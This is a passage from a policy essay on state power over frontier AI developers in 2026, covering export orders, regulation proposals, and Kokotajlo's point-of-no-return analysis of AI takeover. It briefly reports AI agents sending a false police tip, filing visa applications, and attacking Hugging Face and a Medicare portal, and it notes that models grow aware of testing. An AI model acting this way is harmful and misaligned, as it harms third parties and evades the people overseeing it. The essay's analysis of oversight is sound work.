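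The order also restricted access rather than research, since it did not forbid Anthropic's American employees to use the models or train better ones. A developer that kept its best model in-house and sold only the results would have had less to lose from such an order.

Export controls are also less useful once people can get the same technology elsewhere. In the 1990s, the United States tried to restrict exports of strong encryption and failed because such software became freely available around the world. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic's model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* points out that frontier models, unlike that software, run in their developers' data centres and can be switched off there. But open-weight models are only about four to seven months behind them on hacking tasks, so a ban on one company's model can probably keep most people from getting a given level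 of skill for months rather than years.

### Who may use new models

On 17 July, CNBC reported that the administration was now deciding, through a programme called Gold Eagle, which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Constantin notes that the report relied on two people familiar with the matter, and that the White House called participation "voluntary".

Both accounts could be accurate. A company that had just lost its best models for 19 days might find it hard to decline a voluntary request from the same government. The reported conditions for ending the June ban also fit CNBC's account, since they covered release procedures for future models. But two unnamed sources cannot establish how often officials changed a partner list, or what would have happened if a company had ignored those officials.

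Glasswing and Daybreak had let the developers decide who could repair their own software first. If CNBC is right, the government took over part of that power, but it could still choose only among users of a model that a developer had decided to offer. Nothing in CNBC's report suggests that officials could make a company release a model it wanted to withhold.

On 4 October, Trump set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to recommend how to oversee AI. Soon afterwards, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police and, between May and August, submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's website (MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*). The task force responded that it was "not optional" for companies to report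 such incidents and repair the harm, but its statement named no penalties (RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*).

RMF24, citing Axios, reports that Anthropic found these incidents in late September and then told the authorities. As with the Medicare breach, a government learned from the developer what AI agents had done on the government's website months earlier. Officials can order a developer to stop something only once they know it is happening.

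The task force's vice chair, Scott Kupor, said that officials would not "just sit around and wait for the companies" to report on themselves (MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*). He suggested that independent auditors could report to company boards while officials could still check compliance and enforce the rules. This was still a proposal in October.

### Voluntary rules, lobbying and advisers

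The Trump administration has mostly relied on companies' promises rather than legal orders. On 29 September, the leading AI companies signed a White House accord that commits them to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary and, in Trump's words, "morally binding", so a company that breaks it risks a scandal but would not be fined.

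*AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes an industry that is starting to govern itself. It compares the industry's leaders with the robber barons because their companies are writing their own safety rules and deciding how to share their wealth. Anthropic has pledged 5 per cent of its shares to a public benefit fund, a stake worth about $75 billion at the price investors paid in November. Sam Altman has suggested giving the US government 5 per cent of OpenAI, which would let the government profit from a company it might have to restrain.

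Giving away shares is a use of wealth that any very rich company could imitate. Writing the safety rules is closer to power through AI, because outsiders know too little about unreleased models to write good rules without the developers' help. But the companies govern themselves with the president's permission, which he could withdraw.

AI companies are also spending more on lobbying the US government. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, 22 per cent more than in the previous quarter and nearly 60 per cent more than a year earlier. Congress is considering at least 99 bills related to AI. The companies differ in what they want from it, and some favour more oversight.

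Lobbying is an ordinary kind of influence, and $7.5 million is a small sum for these companies, less than 0.05 per cent of Anthropic's revenue alone in that quarter. The growth in lobbying is also ambiguous evidence about who has power. Companies that could ignore the government would have no reason to lobby it, so the rising budgets partly reflect how much harm they think it could do them.

A developer's owner can also gain influence from inside the government. On 30 September, Hegseth commissioned Project Meridian, a panel that will recommend how the United States can keep its military advantage. Its leaders include Elon Musk, whose companies include a frontier developer, and Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril. International Business Times UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* reports that a federal judge ordered the Pentagon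 on 23 November to preserve the panel's records. Three watchdog groups, including POGO, claim that the panel breaks the law on open meetings and balanced membership, and the case is unresolved. If an owner's advice shapes what the military buys, the government's power to replace one developer could benefit another.

### How far each side needs the other

The Economist concluded from the June order that the American government is now the gatekeeper to frontier AI. Four months later, VandeHei and Allen described it as largely hands-off. The accounts are compatible because The Economist was describing the government's powers, while VandeHei and Allen were describing how it chooses to use them. A government that prefers voluntary promises can still switch off a model if it knows the model exists.

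The dispute over Claude suggests instead that the government and developers need each other. The government uses frontier models for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber defence, and in February Claude was the only such model available on the military's classified systems. Hegseth could threaten to do without it because other companies were willing to take Anthropic's place. Even so, replacing Claude was slow. The Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and ETV Bharat described the removal as still under way in late September.

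The government's position would have been much weaker if every leading developer had refused the same two uses. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but in a personal capacity, and other suppliers made agreements with the Pentagon. Competition between developers therefore gives the state power over each of them. A developer with a long lead, or a group of developers that agreed on common limits, would be much harder to replace.

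The Defense Production Act might let the US government take a model that its developer refuses to sell, but that model would soon be outdated. If capability doubles every four months, a model seized today would be about an eighth as capable as the best new ones in a year. To keep up, the government would need the developer's researchers to build the next model, and they could resign. The government wouldn't need their cooperation to order the developer to stop, so its power to stop a developer is much more secure than its power to direct one.

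Developers depend on the state in turn. They need its permission to export their models, its courts to enforce their contracts and its help against foreign spies. Their data centres are large, fixed and easy to find. A company can move its headquarters, but it could not move several hundred megawatts of computing equipment before officials noticed. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon, a powerful customer, and still prosper, but it could not keep selling Fable 5 for even one evening after the Commerce Department told it to stop.

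### Countries without frontier developers

Allied countries had no part in either decision. When Anthropic turned off its models in June, European laboratories that had built them into their research lost access without notice. France's research minister, Philippe Baptiste, warned that this "kill switch" threatened progress in mathematics and the sciences, according to IO+. A European Commission spokesman said that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners, and that the case showed why Europe needs more technological sovereignty. Neither statement is reported to have restored access sooner.

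The Economist expects access to AI to be tiered, as it is for fighter aircraft. The United States kept the F-22 for itself and sold its allies the F-35. It might likewise keep the best AI for its own military and cyber operations, give allies the next best, and let everyone else buy a weakened version. Even a small gap between these tiers could matter in cybersecurity, because an attacker needs only one overlooked flaw.

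Foreign customers' access also depends on the developer's own choices. Amodei says that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. This shows that a company can decide which foreigners may use its models without a government order, though few people in Washington would object to that particular decision.

Allies can fall back on open-weight models, which nobody can switch off from abroad. They would still need computers to run them, and The Economist estimates that the United States has perhaps 15 times as much computing power as Europe. Catching up would require electricity as well as money. By June 2025, projects in Britain were asking for 125 gigawatts of new grid connections, about three times as much as seven months earlier and more than twice the country's peak power use. OpenAI paused a data-centre project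 there in April, citing regulation and the cost of energy.

A few allies have leverage over American developers, who need chips made in Taiwan with Dutch machines. The Dutch or Taiwanese government could seriously harm these developers by restricting exports. But the harm would come slowly, because existing data centres would keep running without new chips, whereas the June order took effect the same evening. Restrictions would also hurt the country's own most valuable companies. Most other allies have no comparable product, so they can only ask for access or spend years building an alternative.

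### China's control over its developers

The Chinese government has controlled its developers' public AI services more formally than the US government has. In 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The rules required companies to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public any service that could sway opinion or mobilise people. They also banned content calling for the overthrow of the state. Chinese officials could therefore object to a service before its launch, whereas the US government acted against Fable 5 only after people had started using it.

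The Chinese rules had a gap similar to the one in the June order. They did not apply to AI that a company developed or used without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they gave officials little power over unreleased models. The Communist Party can pressure companies in other ways, but the public learns little about them.

The US government can keep American companies from selling a capability, but it cannot stop a Chinese company from giving away the same capability in an open-weight model a few months later. Kupor gave this as a reason not to slow down American AI. He said there is "no magical kill switch" that would make America's adversaries stop as well.

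## What early power means for regulation and the timing of risks

Kokotajlo thinks people could lose their ability to prevent a catastrophe while the world economy is still growing at its usual rate. Much planning starts from forecasts of transformative AI, and a legislator who reads that it may arrive in 2035 could conclude that the serious risks begin around then. If Kokotajlo is right, a government that waits until then could be too late to stop a developer.

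### The point of no return

Kokotajlo argues that forecasters should try to predict when the point of no return will come rather than when growth will accelerate. That point could be the day a developer deploys a hostile AI or finishes training it, or an earlier time when weaker systems have already set events on a bad course. He expects people to lose influence gradually over an extended period rather than on a single day.

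Faster growth and a point of no return would both be effects of AI, but different abilities may cause them, after different delays. Let t_P be the year in which AI gains the abilities that lead to a point of no return, and d_P the delay before it follows. Let t_G and d_G be the same for faster growth. The point of no return comes first if

t_P + d_P < t_G + d_G

Suppose that AI able to speed up the economy exists in 2030 but takes eight years to spread, so growth picks up in 2038. Suppose also that AI able to overpower its opponents arrives in 2033 and needs only one year to do so. People would then irreversibly lose control in 2034, four years before growth picks up, even though the economically useful AI came first.

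Such delays are plausible. The economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt have summarised research on how steam engines, electric dynamos and computers could reduce output at first because adopting them required costly reorganisation. But an AI trying to seize power would only have to defeat those who could stop it, without reorganising an economy.

Kokotajlo's main historical example is European conquest. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. World output was still roughly on the path it had followed since antiquity, and its growth did not pick up strongly until about 1850. Nobody in the year 1000 could have said which region would dominate the world, but by 1700 it was fairly clear, and the losing side could do little about it.

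He warns against relying heavily on this analogy and says he takes Christiano's objection to it seriously. The example still shows that military power can shift dramatically without a rise in world growth. It is weaker evidence that a company could gain power in the same way, because the conquerors had states behind them.

AI tools could also persuade people of false beliefs about AI itself, which might leave them unable to agree on safeguards even if economic output barely changed. The evidence for this is currently weak, because most of the persuasive effect that Hackenburg and colleagues measured faded within months.

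Christiano still expects growth to accelerate first. He thinks output is a good indicator of military and political change, and that AI products will take much less time to develop than earlier technologies. Companies could then deploy an AI system and speed up the economy in the months or years before a much better one appears. Kokotajlo found some of Christiano's examples helpful but did not change his mind.

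Events in 2026 support each of them in part. Anthropic's revenue shows that companies can deploy AI quickly, as Christiano expected. But Claude Mythos Preview could already attack weakly defended networks when that revenue was only a few hundredths of a per cent of world output. In September, Amodei warned that within six to 12 months misaligned agents might build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, according to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express. Damage of $300 billion would be a disaster, but only about 0.3 per cent of a year's world output.

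Kokotajlo suggests instead judging a takeoff by the conditions before the point of no return. He would ask whether people had received warnings and understood the risks, whether several projects had comparable AI, how much AI systems differed from one another, and how strange the world had become. These conditions are harder to measure than economic output, but a government can observe most of them while it still has time to act.

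A government also needs time to legislate. If Congress takes two years to pass a law and capability doubles every four months, the law will first apply to models about 64 times as capable as those that prompted it. Legislators therefore have to write rules for systems that do not exist yet.

### What each view implies for rules

The four views about early power lead to different rules:

| View | What should trigger a rule | When duties should begin | Whom to restrict |
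|---|---|---|---|
| Effects build up gradually | Capability, then visible effects | At release, with stricter duties as effects grow | Developers and operators |
| A modest lead gives outsized power | Capability in specific fields | At training and internal use | Leading developers |
| Decisive power needs a leap | Signs that AI research is accelerating | Before training | Every frontier developer |
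| Adoption gives power | Harm or dependence in everyday use | When people put AI to work | Operators, and developers that lock customers in |

An economic trigger makes the most sense on the adoption view. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reduce uncertainty about AI and make society more resilient. They argue that drastic measures against uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be normal technology.

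A rule triggered by growth would have missed Mythos Preview. Rules on users would not have covered OpenAI's July agents, because OpenAI itself was running them in a test. Better defences are worth having on all four views, but duties that begin at release do not cover unreleased models, which probably give developers their greatest advantage.

Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* reports that Altman conceded in September that companies' older safety policies focused on finished models rather than on what happens while developers build them. OpenAI now writes a safety case, an explicit argument that the work will be safe, before any large reinforcement learning run that it expects to raise a model's capabilities significantly.

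### Cotra's two rules

On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposes two rules to stop a leading company from gaining the power of a nation state. A company would have to sell outsiders access to any model it uses internally. It would also have to train its models to obey the law rather than the company, and have internal controls to stop anyone, including the chief executive, from secretly training them otherwise. A third party would have to verify both.

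The sales rule would limit a developer's power to keep a capability to itself. Banks and rival companies could use the same model that the developer's staff use, so they could look for the same software flaws. But they might not be able to afford to run it at the same scale as a large developer.

The rule would also give criminals a chance to buy dangerous models. A developer that considered a model unsafe to sell would have to stop using it internally, even to repair software or study the model's faults. An exception for safety work would solve this but create a loophole, because a developer could call much of its research safety work. A better version might let public agencies and vetted defenders use any internal model, though somebody would have to choose the defenders.

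Making AI obey the law would limit a developer's power to direct systems that others depend on. It would address Cotra's fear of police and armies full of double agents. It would also have eased the D.C. Circuit's worry that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse authorised military work.

The law can permit dangerous things, however. Amodei objected to some surveillance of Americans being legal, so a model that always followed the law might help with it. In June, he proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that fully autonomous weapons should be subject to court orders and legislation as well as to commanders' orders. This relies on courts being able to act before the weapons do.

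### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's June plan resembled aviation safety rules. Independent testers would examine large models for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block a model's release or withdraw the model. In November, Amodei proposed five principles that would also cover training and internal use.

The rules Amodei proposes would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

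| Principle | Main requirement | Power it would check |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess risks when training and internal use begin, and report serious incidents | Keeping dangers secret |
| Testing and auditing | Let officials block release, training or internal use if the risk is unacceptable | Using a dangerous model despite objections |
| Embedded evaluators | Give outsiders access similar to an employee's | Being the only judge of one's own safety |
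| Speed limit | Wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors | Letting AI research accelerate without people |
| Pacing | Block models that pass capability thresholds without matching safety improvements | Advancing faster than safeguards |

The testing rule would close the main gap in the government's 12 June order, which restricted access to Anthropic's models but did not stop its American staff from using them. Evaluators inside the company could tell officials that a model existed, but they would need the right to report their findings without redactions like those METR had to accept.

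The waiting period is the most original proposal. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. People would have time to study a new model before it helped build the next one. Safety work could continue during the wait, and a qualified agency could extend it.

How much this slows a company depends on how useful the new model is. Suppose it would make research s times as fast as the old model does, and researchers keep using the old one during a wait of W days. They then fall behind by

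delay = W × (1 − 1/s)

| Research speed with the new model, compared with the old | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 4 times | 11 days | 45 days | 68 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The rule would therefore be a small burden while each new model helps only slightly more than the last, but the burden would grow much larger as AI took over the research. A 90-day wait would also limit a company to about four generations of models a year, however fast its AI works, compared with about 26 under a 14-day wait.

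A mandatory 90-day wait would do less to reduce one company's lead over another. In the earlier example, the leader quadruples its research speed four months before its rival and becomes 16 times as capable. If both companies have to wait 90 days, both speed up three months later and the leader still becomes 16 times as capable, so preventing one company from dominating would require another rule as well.

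A developer might also avoid the wait by training many models, each only a little better than the last. The regulator would have to add up these improvements and check whether supposed safety research was improving the next model. Amodei has not proposed values for the capability thresholds, so we can't yet tell which models his rules would stop.

### Limits agreed between developers

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that developers agree not to pass a first limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. More limits would follow, and he would base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and other tests. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other AI systems read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

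Pachocki expects current methods of checking models to get worse as models become more aware of when people are testing them. He also thinks AI could bring many rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, too fast for safety work to keep up.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports scores as the logarithm of perplexity, where lower is better. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, each score corresponds to the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigned to the correct next tokens.

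| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability | Ability that appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematical questions |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown |

Only seven percentage points on this scale separate GPT-4 from a model that solves famous mathematical problems. Pachocki says it was not obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which score, so a limit set slightly too loosely could let a dangerous ability through.

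A common limit based on perplexity would also have that measure's known weaknesses. Google DeepMind researchers say a low score does not prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki has not named a first limit or a date.

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a broader version in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. At the first, they would have to show that people can still monitor the models. Altman and Brockman think a perfectly aligned AI could still escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding.

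This limit would do more to check AI systems' power over people than some people's power over others. A company could still use an AI that stays within the limit to break into other companies' computers. Altman and Brockman hope that competition between many companies will prevent such a concentration of power, but their limits do not guarantee it.

Pachocki's and Altman's plans also don't settle how limits would be enforced. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the essay by Altman and Brockman gives governments no specific role and does not say who would verify the limits or punish a company that broke them. It adds that outsiders cannot check OpenAI's perplexity scores, because the company measures them on its own private code.

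An agreement between rivals could even increase their joint power, because a government could less easily play one developer off against another. US antitrust law restricts such agreements for similar reasons. Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine* (2026) reports that in September Amodei said companies would need an exemption to coordinate on pace, and Altman answered that they could begin building public confidence without one. Each company can write its own safety cases and admit its own evaluators, but it is harder for companies to commit to stopping at the same limit without coordinating.

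### What developers have done on their own

Developers had weakened their earlier promises before they began to slow down. Semafor reported that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Such a pledge is weakest when several companies are close together, as they are now.

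OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In September, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. Altman and Brockman say the second pause hurt OpenAI's competitive position, and they complain that the company makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

Anthropic may extend its six-week delay in pretraining its next model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company says no security incident prompted the delay. If capability doubles every four months, a rival that kept working would gain about 27 per cent on Anthropic in six weeks. The real gain is probably smaller, because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research.

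The company has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security and is moving more than 100 others. It has found and repaired over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. It will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for capabilities research. Amodei calls these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments, and admits that 14 days is far less than he wants the law to require.

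Some of these measures reduce the developer's power more than others. The 14-day wait limits what Anthropic can do with its own best model. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic has also delayed the general release of some frontier models until it can better detect misuse. That protects the public from criminals, but it leaves Anthropic's staff with more capable models than anyone else has, so delaying a release can increase a company's advantage even though pausing training can reduce it.

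Critics doubt the companies' motives. After an earlier Anthropic proposal for a global slowdown, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he thought Amodei wanted to continue at full speed. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI says that Anthropic lobbies for minimal oversight despite what Amodei writes in his essays. In October, a leaked draft bill from the company proposed overriding state laws, but Amodei now wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

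Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the six-week delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. One day's trading can have many causes, but the rise suggests that investors did not expect the delay to seriously damage the company. Anthropic would give stronger evidence of its commitment if it extended the delay while a rival overtook it.

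### Laws that reach internal use

Existing laws do not give officials all the powers Amodei proposes. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from internal use, and to send summaries of their internal-use assessments to the state. Amodei describes SB 53, New York's RAISE Act (which takes effect on 1 January 2027) and Illinois' SB 315 as transparency laws. These laws rely on developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents.

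The EU AI Act focuses on models that a company puts on the European market. Its preamble excludes models used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights. A model that only helps its developer design another model may therefore fall outside the law until the developer sells something built on it.

### Regulatory capture and liability

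David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, thinks Anthropic's proposals serve its own interests. In October 2025, he accused the company of "regulatory capture", which means shaping the rules so that a regulator protects established firms. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026) quotes him later calling pre-release testing a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American vehicle-licensing offices known for their queues. He expects approvals to take years, as they often do for aircraft and drugs, and China to win in the meantime.

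Amodei's rules would exempt smaller companies, so most start-ups would never join this queue. But a company that wanted to reach the frontier would face the full cost just as it began to compete. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, objects that large developers can afford many lawyers and would use the rules to keep others out.

This accusation applies less to the waiting period, which most disadvantages a company whose new models greatly speed up its research. That describes Anthropic better than a newcomer. Mandatory testing raises more concern, because a large company can spread the cost over more sales. Public funding for tests and a deadline for decisions would reduce that advantage.

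Bolt (2026) reports in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* that Sacks also argues developers can slow down without permission. He would discipline them through product liability instead of an approval system. Constantin (2026) notes in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Europe has already chosen strict product liability, with new rules starting on 9 December.

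Liability would give a developer a reason to prevent harm without an official having to approve each model. However, victims can sue only if they know what happened, and Australia's government did not notice the attack on its Medicare portal until OpenAI reported it. A company also cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth. Refusing to share a powerful model, or using it to get ahead of everyone else, may cause no harm that a court would recognise.

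Amodei wants liability as well as regulation, and says that complying with the rules should not by itself shield companies from liability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability is vital but not enough on its own.

### A regulator with too much power

Le Pogam also objects that Amodei wants to give officials a kill switch but does not explain how to keep them in check. Events in 2026 support this concern. A federal judge found that the government had punished Anthropic for its criticism, and the Commerce Department lifted its June controls without ever explaining them. If officials could also block training and internal use, they could stop an unpopular company's research altogether.

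Amodei did address the problem in June. He would limit the government's blocking power to four named risks, add protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and let licensed private organisations do the testing. The November plan also calls for clear procedures, but it adds national security to the subjects of testing. National security is a much vaguer ground than biological weapons, and the Pentagon acted against Anthropic on that ground.

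A court could review each order, but a developer might lose most of its lead to a wrongful order before a judge ruled. If orders took effect only after a long review, a dangerous model might keep running in the meantime. Both risks would be smaller if emergency orders were short and expired unless the agency published its reasons and a court agreed.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supports slowing AI development only if no handful of bodies can control how it is done, and he wants many countries, fields and academics to have a say. Wide representation would make political favouritism harder, but it could also slow emergency decisions to stop a developer.

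### Level rivals and a slower race

Cotra sees a conflict between preventing one company from dominating and preventing AI from escaping control. If several companies have equally good models, each has less time to make its models safe, because a short delay may put it behind. She also thinks a government would find it hard to keep the companies' models equally good.

A lead gives a developer time to be careful, but also more power. Forethought warns in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* that a company that develops AI safely could still gain illegitimate power by keeping control of an AI workforce equal to millions of top experts.

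Anthropic hopes to lead what Amodei calls a race to the top, in which safer practices attract staff and customers, and competitors copy them. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence in order to lead on safety, so it encourages its rivals to race as well as to compete on safety. OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators supports Amodei's view. But Anthropic also weakened its pledge and kept its freedom to continue when rivals were close, which supports Mowshowitz's objection.

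A common waiting period eases this conflict between American companies, since no company loses its place by obeying, but it does not bind Chinese developers. If each new model doubled research speed, a 90-day wait would set American companies back 45 days per generation, and four generations would erase a six-month lead over Chinese developers. If each model instead made research 1.2 times as fast, the total delay over four generations would be two months.

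Amodei would protect the American lead with export controls on chips and limits on China's remote use of data centres, while seeking cooperation on safety. Slower progress at the frontier would also leave Chinese companies with less to copy. The disadvantages of waiting could still become large if AI took over most research, which is also when an unsupervised race would be most dangerous.
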